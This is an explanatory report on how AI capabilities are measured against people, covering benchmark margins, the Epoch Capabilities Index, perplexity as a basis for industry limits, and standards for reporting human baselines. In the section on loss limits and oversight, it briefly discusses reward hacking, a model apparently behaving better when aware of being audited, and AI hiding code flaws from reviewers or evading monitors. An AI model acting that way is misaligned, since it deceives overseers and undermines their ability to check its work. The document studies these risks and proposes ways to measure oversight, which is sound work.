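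Coverage is a good measure because it shows breadth and depends on a stated rule. It would replace "better at most tasks" with a number that anyone could recompute. Chojecki requires 95% coverage for superintelligence, but also a sufficient margin in every family, so the real requirement is 100%, as Chojecki acknowledges.

The margin is the weak part, since it measures how sure testers can be that a lead exists and not how large the lead is. Suppose an AI scores 0.01 higher than the experts on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10:

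| Tasks in the family | Lead | Margin | Superhuman at a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.5 | No |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | No |
| 400 | 0.01 | 2 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | Yes |

The system is equally good in every row. A larger test can't create a lead where none exists, but it can make a trivial lead count as a "superhuman" margin. A small test can also make a substantial lead fall short. Chojecki allows families with as few as five tasks, and in a family that small the AI needs an average lead of about 0.9 standard deviations to pass. With 500 tasks, it needs only a tenth of that. Testers could therefore raise a system's coverage by writing more tasks for the families it narrowly fails.

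Chojecki ranks systems on a fixed set of tasks, which makes comparisons between those systems fair. Comparing results across different sets of tasks requires another number. Dividing the lead by *s* alone gives 0.1 in every row of the table, which is a small lead no matter how many tasks the testers write.

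## How can AI be measured when people no longer serve as the yardstick?

Experts can grade an AI system's work reliably only while they are better at the work than the system is. David Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, researchers could have asked grandmasters to grade chess programs' moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s, the method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win games. A decade later, the engines were better than every grandmaster, so the grades would have been meaningless.

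Chess engines can be measured even after they surpass people, because they can play each other. Games between engines showed that they didn't pull far ahead of the best human players until about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A grandmaster who kept losing to an engine might not have been able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly stronger. Many fields have no such contest, so Manheim expects AI to pass the best humans in some of them without anyone knowing.

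### A correct diagnosis that counts as an error

Suppose an AI system spots a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. If the benchmark uses doctors' judgements as its answer key, the finding counts as a false alarm.

To see how this affects a score, suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients have tumours, and doctors can see 50 of them on the scans. One system flags exactly those 50, and a better one flags all 60. The table gives each system's F1 score, the measure used in the CheXNet study, against two answer keys.

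| System | Doctors' labels as the key | True tumours as the key |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the 50 that doctors see | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Flags all 60 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A system that goes beyond human level earns no extra marks for it on a saturated benchmark, but on this one it would lose marks. Training a system on the doctors' labels would also teach it to miss the same things doctors miss.

Researchers could correct the answer key by checking the patients' later health. The other ten might develop visible cancers within a year, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back and check. An AI's treatment advice is even harder to check, because doctors will reject a drug they believe is harmful, and nobody will learn how the patient would have done on it.

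A better answer key raises the highest level of skill a test can measure, but doesn't remove the limit. In Microsoft's diagnostic study, for example, MAI-DxO could outscore doctors who worked alone, but not the specialists whose diagnoses formed the key.

Some of Manheim's remarks about current AI are out of date. He wrote that coding systems weren't yet at human level and that AI was getting close to the best human mathematicians. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding tasks, and in November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. This progress was easy to notice because computers can check code and proofs, which supports his argument. He had predicted that people would probably know when AI surpassed them at mathematics, because it would prove things they couldn't.

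### When AI systems compete with each other

A contest works without human graders only if its rules decide the winner, as they do in Go. Translation has no such rules. If two AI systems translate the same novel, someone has to judge which version is better, and that judge may be a weaker translator than either system.

Elo ratings, which are calculated from contest results, compare players only within one pool. If every system in the pool improves equally, their ratings don't show the progress. Testers can solve this by keeping old versions as opponents, as DeepMind did to show that AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than an earlier AlphaGo.

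A pool of similar systems may also share a weakness that none of them exploits. KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself, but it didn't learn from those games to avoid the ring trick.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. On tasks like this, people can check the work of a system that far outperforms them.

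A computer can also check a mathematical proof, so that no person has to read every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading than the proof.

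The proof is excellent evidence that AI can help do something no mathematician had managed in 167 years, but it is less useful as a measurement. Alpöge guided the approach, so the result is the joint work of a person and an AI. A proof is also either right or wrong, so it doesn't show how far ahead of mathematicians the system is. Testers could count how many open problems each system solves, but nobody knows in advance how hard an open problem is.

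Most checks are also less complete than Lean's. A program that passes 1,000 tests can still fail on the next input. Much valuable work, such as choosing a company's strategy, has no quick check, which is one reason METR says capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can settle some questions that experts can't. For example, Manheim says that AI-driven cars already get into fewer accidents than human drivers, and people can count crashes without judging the quality of the driving.

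Still, outcomes don't always show how good a system is. AI-driven cars have to obey speed limits, so crash counts don't show whether they would remain safer than people at much higher speeds. And once a car hardly ever crashes, a better one can reduce crashes only slightly.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by November, so a one-year study of Fable 5's diagnoses would describe a model that most people had stopped using. Acting on a prediction can change the outcome too. If an AI warns that a bank will fail and regulators respond by rescuing it, the warning may look wrong.

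### Two answers that can't both be right

When nobody can say whether an answer is correct, people may still be able to show that it contradicts another answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to chess positions, forecasts and legal judgements, and found mistakes in all three:

- A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent.
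- GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve.
- An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

These checks can show the minimum size of an error. Suppose an AI forecaster puts a 70% chance on a bill passing and a 40% chance on it not passing. The true probabilities must add up to 100%, so the two forecasts are wrong by a combined total of at least 10 percentage points, even if nobody finds out what happens to the bill.

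A consistency check can reveal errors, but it can't establish a maximum error or show that the answers are correct. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes this check perfectly but is useless. A system that is wrong in the same way every time also passes.

A failed check doesn't show that a system is worse than people, either, since people contradict themselves too. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies regardless of how well the models performed. The checks also depend on people choosing sensible rules. The rule for records follows from what a record is, while the rule for bail assumes that an extra felony should never help a defendant.

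### One scale for many benchmarks

Every benchmark eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both.

The idea comes from school examinations. Suppose models A and B took an old test, and models B and C took a harder new one. B's two results show how much harder the new test is, so researchers can compare A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same numerical scale.

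Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula for the expected score has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with the benchmark as the opponent. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models get better. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published results.

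Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show why the slope matters. The first three rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the last follows from the formula.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models well at index scores around 145 but can't separate them at 174, where WeirdML scores can still rise a little. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

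According to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch AI reported later that month that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses an arbitrary scale with no maximum, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Fable 5.2 therefore leads GPT-5 by 24 points, somewhat more than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

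According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a gain of 24 points would raise GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to about 64 hours. METR's highest figure for public models in November was 27 hours, on different tasks, so the conversion is rough at best.

Small gaps between scores mean little. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a list that runs to December 2025 gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 and GPT-5.2 a score of 152, but the interval for each score is about 7 or 8 points wide.

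Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train models specifically for well-known tests, which makes those models look more capable than they are. A highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

The index's main limitation for comparing AI with people is that nobody has marked a human level on the scale. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points higher than GPT-5, but the index doesn't show whether either is ahead of a lawyer. Epoch AI could give people the same tests and calculate a human ECI, but one number would probably describe them badly, because the tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. Since every benchmark needs an answer key, the index also can't cover work that nobody knows how to grade.

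### Perplexity: the text is the answer key

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a huge collection of documents. Testers can measure this skill on new documents without experts, because the real next token is the right answer.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take the negative natural logarithm. The average of these values is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, the last three words might give:

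| Next token | Model's probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.125 | 2.08 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.39 |

The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, which is equivalent to picking from four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. The loss can't fall to zero on ordinary text, because even a perfect predictor couldn't determine whether the writer would choose "chocolate" or "coffee".

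In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should compare their models this way. He thinks that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a computer can store predictable text with a shorter code.

The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists Pachocki's reasons for using perplexity. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later and possibly riskier stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. That makes it a candidate measure for the shared limits that OpenAI has proposed.

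To start the comparison, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its own models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.761 to choosing among about 2.1.

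Pretraining loss has recently started falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits there isn't much of this text.

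Perplexity has no human reference point either, and it's hard to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI's unreleased November model, at 0.732, is less than three months of progress away from 0.70. But people learned about the mathematics by trying the models, not from the loss curve. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

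Different companies' loss figures aren't comparable yet. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the two companies measure loss on different texts and in different units. For example, a loss of 0.96 per token becomes 0.24 per character if tokens average four characters.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

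The most important limitation is that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Losses are also comparable only between models from the same company. 机器之心 reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so they don't match Epoch AI's exactly.

| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
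|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal losses but differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, but not the most.

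The longer record supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but they score 126 and 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). According to 机器之心, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, while METR found no equal acceleration in the ECI. Any formula for converting loss into ability would have failed in at least one of these periods.

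Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how training ends or mixing in other training goals. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a bad figure does the company almost no harm. To get a bad score on a general capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

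The remaining objection is about safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would probably train smaller models with more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

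This is the weakest of Kaplan's arguments, as he partly concedes. It rests on four models from one company, and the largest also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the auditors. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Stanciuc quotes Pachocki's call for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan argues convincingly against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that. Kaplan and Pachocki mainly disagree about which measurement should matter most. Kaplan prefers a capability index applied after training, along with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

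### How much progress would a loss limit miss?

Ivanov has estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same, using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After correcting for differences in how models divide text into tokens, Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from its log-perplexity and release date.

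At a fixed perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). If a limit froze perplexity for two years, models would still gain about 14 points, compared with about 27 without the limit.

The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This partly answers the criticism that newer models may look better on OpenAI's curve only because their training includes more code.

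Ivanov doesn't claim that the estimate applies to the leading closed models. It could be too low for them, because companies that couldn't reduce loss would put more effort into everything else. It could also be somewhat too high, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers train harder for benchmarks, and those gains would count as progress at a fixed loss. Either way, a loss limit would probably slow progress without stopping it.

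### Are people the wrong target?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that researchers should stop treating human ability as the goal. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with computers, and that people call him good because humans in general are bad at the game.

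Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people don't see the gaps in their own abilities. They therefore consider copying human abilities a poor goal for AI, because nobody can do many of the tasks that would be valuable. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that brains are very general, since with enough time, memory and data a brain could learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

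One proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which means a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. The proposed measure is how quickly the system adapts to a new task. This is sensible because a list of tasks that a system can already do is never complete. A test could count the hours or examples a system needs to reach a set standard in an unfamiliar field.

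Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human performance makes a poor final goal, but their definition still uses it as a reference point. To decide whether a system has learned to "exceed humans", someone has to choose a comparison group and measure its performance. The word "important" in the definition is also as open to dispute as "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter.

Another, practical reason to keep measuring AI against people is that people have to supervise it. A chess engine can be better than Carlsen by any margin without causing trouble, but an AI that writes a bank's software becomes more dangerous once it can hide a flaw from the bank's reviewers. Neither the ECI nor perplexity shows when that happens. The relevant comparison is between the AI and those reviewers, working with their usual tools.

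Testers can measure how well reviewers catch flaws in an AI's code even when the AI is the better programmer. They ask it to hide a particular flaw in each of 100 programs, so they know the right answers, and then count how many flaws the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 95 flaws from one model and 60 from its successor, oversight has become weaker. The result may still be too optimistic if a model could hide kinds of flaws the testers didn't think to request.

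Companies have begun to propose such measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measures of how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures. Kaplan's proposed tests of whether models can evade monitoring have a similar purpose. If AI systems do most of that monitoring, the tests will also have to show whether people can tell when the monitors are wrong.

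## How should a claim to outperform people be tested and reported?

A claim that an AI system outperforms people needs a named group of people, a test that is fair to both sides and a margin with its uncertainty. Most benchmark reports leave out at least one of these. For *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about pictures. Of these, 52 give no human score, and another 28 give a score without the number of people it is based on. Only one report mentions a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution.

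The missing details can change whether a model appears to outperform people. Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 picture questions under four conditions and gave the same questions to 20 AI models. People who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score and six beat the second.

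The published human score on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, is 98.95%. In the *HumanVQA* experiment, people scored at most 60.6% on V\* questions, where guessing would get 50%. They probably couldn't make out the details, because the pictures were shown at a fixed size with no way to zoom in. A model that scored 80% would be about 19 points above the *HumanVQA* baseline but about 19 points below the published one.

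### What the checklists ask for

In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and proposed a checklist for reporting them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) draw on that review in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological abilities. They cite failings from it such as samples that are too small, claims of scoring "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise, and tests shortened for people, which makes their scores hard to compare with the models'.

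Under STREAM, a report with a human baseline should give:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample;
- their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the AI's;
- the time and resources they had, what motivated them to do well, and how long they typically spent on a question.

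Evaluators following STREAM should also state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this before testing. That would stop a company from choosing its comparison group after seeing the scores. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed study can get full marks if its report is candid. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from that spring with STREAM and found noticeable gaps.

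Translation researchers have more specific advice, because they reran a disputed comparison and changed one part of it at a time. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) used the texts behind Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity for *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*. They make five recommendations:

1. **Use professional translators as judges.** Two professionals rated the human translations significantly above the machine's. Three language-technology researchers did not.
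2. **Judge whole documents, not single sentences.**
3. **Judge fluency as well as accuracy.** Judges who read only the English preferred the human version even one sentence at a time.
4. **Don't edit the human translations heavily for fluency.** A second agency's polished version left out part of the meaning in 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 22 for the first agency and 34 for the machine.
5. **Use texts originally written in the source language, not translations.**

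The fourth recommendation matters well beyond translation. Judges comparing accuracy had no significant preference between the polished version and the machine's, but they clearly preferred the first agency's version to the polished one. Microsoft's system could therefore match or lose to "professional translators" on accuracy, depending on which agency the testers hired.

Läubli and colleagues used only a few judges, one kind of text and one language pair. But the main annual translation contest adopted the second and fifth recommendations in 2019, and an English–Czech system that had outscored human translators the year before scored significantly worse than they did. Current systems make fewer obvious errors, so judges probably need more expertise and context to compare them with professionals.

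### When should people work under a machine's limits?

Psychologists have long studied how a badly designed test can hide what someone can do. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) applies this experience to AI. Its three principles are to design the test around the differences between people and programs, give both sides matching questions, and follow good practice from psychology, which includes running a small pilot study, varying the question order and reporting how much people's scores differed.

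The first principle is the hardest to apply. People get tired, forget instructions and struggle with blurry pictures on small screens, so a low score may reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of skill. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits the researcher Firestone with distinguishing performance (what someone scores) from competence (what they are capable of). The distinction applies to machines too, as the effect of different harnesses on GPT-6 Astra's scores showed.

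People also have the advantage of background knowledge. A driver can predict where pedestrians will appear from knowledge of roads and street signs, which a program trained only to spot pedestrians lacks. Cowley and colleagues suggest controlling for such knowledge when comparing people and programs on one narrow skill.

That design is reasonable for a study of vision, but not for a claim that the program is better than drivers at noticing pedestrians, because drivers use their knowledge of roads. A test meant to support a claim about real work should let people work as they normally do, though a test of one isolated ability can restrict them if the report describes the restriction. Many disputes about fairness, including the one over doctors without textbooks, come from restricting people in a test and then reporting the result as a claim about real work.

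### Designing the comparison

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Naming the three groups is more useful than calling them 36 "humans", because readers can see which group a model beats. But 12 PhD students are too few to show much about how the best PhD students perform.

The people whose answers set the human baseline shouldn't have written the questions. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, recruited a separate group for its baseline, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, and matched each person to questions in their own field. Without that matching, a chemist's errors on biology questions would have lowered the "expert" score.

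The report should also describe how participants were trained, selected and paid. SuperGLUE gave crowdworkers practice questions for BoolQ, its test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and admitted only those who scored at or above the median. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it means that BoolQ's "human performance" came from roughly the better half of the people who practised. A flat fee per question rewards speed, so STREAM's sample report uses an hourly rate with bonuses for high scores.

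People and AI systems should answer the same questions in the same format. When Kang and colleagues gave people the original two to five answer options instead of only two, their accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to depart from a rule at work, gave crowdworkers the same instructions as the models, except for how to enter their answers.

Equal tools are harder to define. *SciPredict* asked both people and models its questions twice, the second time with background information, so it didn't have to choose one rule. Publishing both results lets readers pick the comparison they care about. Time limits should allow for fatigue. *AwarenessBench* gave people up to about five hours and recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes, while models don't need breaks.

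**Individual or pooled answers.** Seven people judged each of *GAIN*'s 1,200 scenarios, so *GAIN* could report either the average person's score or the majority vote's. The two can differ a lot. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. A system that was right 88% of the time would do better than the average person but worse than the majority vote.

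People tend to get the same questions wrong, so a majority vote usually improves on individual scores less than it would if their errors were independent. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing every individual answer. Anyone could then calculate the average score, the majority vote's score and the best person's score.

The answer key should be set independently of both the AI and the people it is compared with. In the emergency-department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, two physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including later visits. Neither o1 nor the two physicians it was compared with had access to those later notes. The physicians who set the key also co-wrote the study and graded the answers, which isn't ideal, though they graded blind.

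Some tasks don't have a good answer key. On a task in *HUME* (2025) that asks which emotion a text expresses, the best model scored 75.4 and people scored 45.8. But the people agreed only weakly with one another (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and *HUME* warns that the model may have learned the labellers' quirks. It would be more accurate to report only that the model predicts these labels better than people do.

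A report claiming that an AI system outperforms people should state the cost of both the system's and the people's work, including preparation, repeated attempts and failed runs. This matters because some systems, such as o3 on ARC-AGI, beat people only with a far larger budget.

### Does a 3.4-point lead on BoolQ mean anything?

People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the best system in early 2023 scored 92.4%. The human score comes from the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 randomly chosen questions, while the system answered all 3,245.

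Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the uncertainty in such a score. It treats the questions as a random sample from all the similar questions that the testers could have asked:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

For people, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

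| | Score | Questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | 100 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| Best system | 92.4% | 3,245 | 0.5 points | ±0.9 points |
| System's lead | 3.4 points | | 3.2 points | ±6.2 points |

The interval for the lead runs from −2.8 to +9.6 points, so the system could be well ahead of these crowdworkers or slightly behind them. The result doesn't establish a lead, but it doesn't show that the two are equal either.

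This calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- **The questions are independent.** If several questions share a passage, they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, another reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error.
- **The voters don't matter.** Five other crowdworkers might have voted differently, which the formula ignores.
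- **The two samples are separate.** In fact the 100 questions come from the full test. With both sides' answers to those 100, Miller's method for paired scores would probably give a narrower margin, because a hard question tends to hurt both sides.
- **Errors follow a bell curve.** This is only roughly true for a high score on 100 questions. *HUME* uses a method that suits small samples better, called the Wilson interval. For BoolQ it gives people a range of 81.4% to 93.7%, which still includes the system's score.
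- **The answer key is correct.** According to the key, a player can be substituted twice in a football match. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the same player can't be. The system's whole lead is worth three or four questions in 100, so a few bad labels could create or erase it.

A larger human study could have settled whether the lead was due to chance. A lead of 3.4 points would just have reached statistical significance with about 350 questions. The testers would have needed about 780 questions, with five answers to each (3,900 in total), to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

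Comparisons between models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a free program for such calculations, reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't statistically significant. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends more elaborate statistical models that often measure the uncertainty more precisely, but the simple formula is enough to show that 100 questions are too few to support a claim of a three-point difference.

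### A sentence that can replace "superhuman"

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks about any human comparison: "which humans, under which conditions, and how was comparability ensured". Most of the answer fits into one sentence:

> *System and version* scored *result* on *task*, against *result* for *number and kind of people* under *conditions*, a difference of *margin* (*95% interval*).

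For BoolQ, the claim would read: "The best system scored 92.4% on BoolQ's 3,245 questions, against 89.0% for the majority vote of five trained crowdworkers on a random 100 of those questions, a difference of 3.4 points (95% interval −2.8 to +9.6)." This wording makes the result harder to exaggerate into a headline that machines read better than people.

The 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues is a harder case, because the AI did do well. Its claim of "superhuman" abilities covered experiments with different comparison groups, so each experiment needs its own sentence. Here is one for the first stage of the emergency-department experiment, with the preprint's own figures:

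> Using only the notes available at triage, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 52 of 79 patients at one Boston hospital. Two internal-medicine physicians, given the same notes and the same limit of five diagnoses, did so for 43 and 38 patients. The model led the better physician by 11 percentage points (95% interval roughly −4 to +27).

The interval uses the same formula as the one for BoolQ. It is probably too wide, because o1 and the physicians diagnosed the same patients and only a paired calculation would account for this. The interval also reflects only chance variation in which patients arrived. It leaves out variation among physicians, because two are too few to estimate it.

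Readers also learn from the rewritten sentence that the comparison group was internists rather than emergency doctors, which they couldn't tell from the word "superhuman". A headline could be "AI model names the right diagnosis more often than two doctors in Boston test", which is less exciting than the original title but tells readers what happened.

### What if the model is out of date before the experts finish?

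Recruiting experts takes months, and AI companies release new models faster than that. A developer could reasonably object that by the time a careful human baseline is finished, the model being compared with it will always be out of date.

The objection holds for the model's score but mostly not for the human one. Experts' abilities change slowly, so testers can measure them once and reuse the result for every new model given the same questions. McCaslin and colleagues mention this as an advantage of human baselines over comparisons with the latest AI. In STREAM's sample report, 15 experts work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of at most $24,000 before bonuses. Divided among six models, that is at most $4,000 per model.

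A human baseline can be reused only if the questions stay secret, because later models may otherwise have trained on them. The report should give the year of the baseline and say whether the experts could use AI. A change in format can also make an old baseline useless. To test its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into one with open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but human scores from the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison.

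A small study can also establish a lead when the gap is large. Suppose experts average 50% on 30 tasks and a model gets 90%. The lead is 40 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points, so the model is clearly ahead of those experts on tasks like these. A 10-point lead on the same 30 tasks would be almost no evidence that the model is better.

The number of people tested also limits the claim. A system exactly as good as the median expert would beat five out of five randomly chosen experts only about 3% of the time. Five wins out of five are therefore decent evidence that a system is better than the typical expert, but very weak evidence that it is better than the best one. A developer with little time could run a study of this size and claim only that the system is better than the typical expert.

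An evaluation may have good reason to leave out a human comparison, and its report should then say that none was made. McCaslin and colleagues expect two kinds of reason. The comparison may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, for example if the task involves making a banned substance. Or it may be uninformative because the task is trivially easy for people or earlier models already scored far above experts. The report should explain which reason applies and give readers another way to judge the score.

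One substitute is a panel of experts who agree, before seeing any results, on which scores would worry them. Another is a stronger model's score, which is quick and inexpensive to get. But this comparison can mislead over time, because if each new model only has to not score much higher than the last one, people may not notice how capable the models have become.

Leaving out a human score is better than borrowing one from a different test or informally testing three colleagues, because other people will quote any number in the report, usually without its caveats. A developer with no usable baseline can write, "The model scored 71% on this test, and we have not tested people on it."
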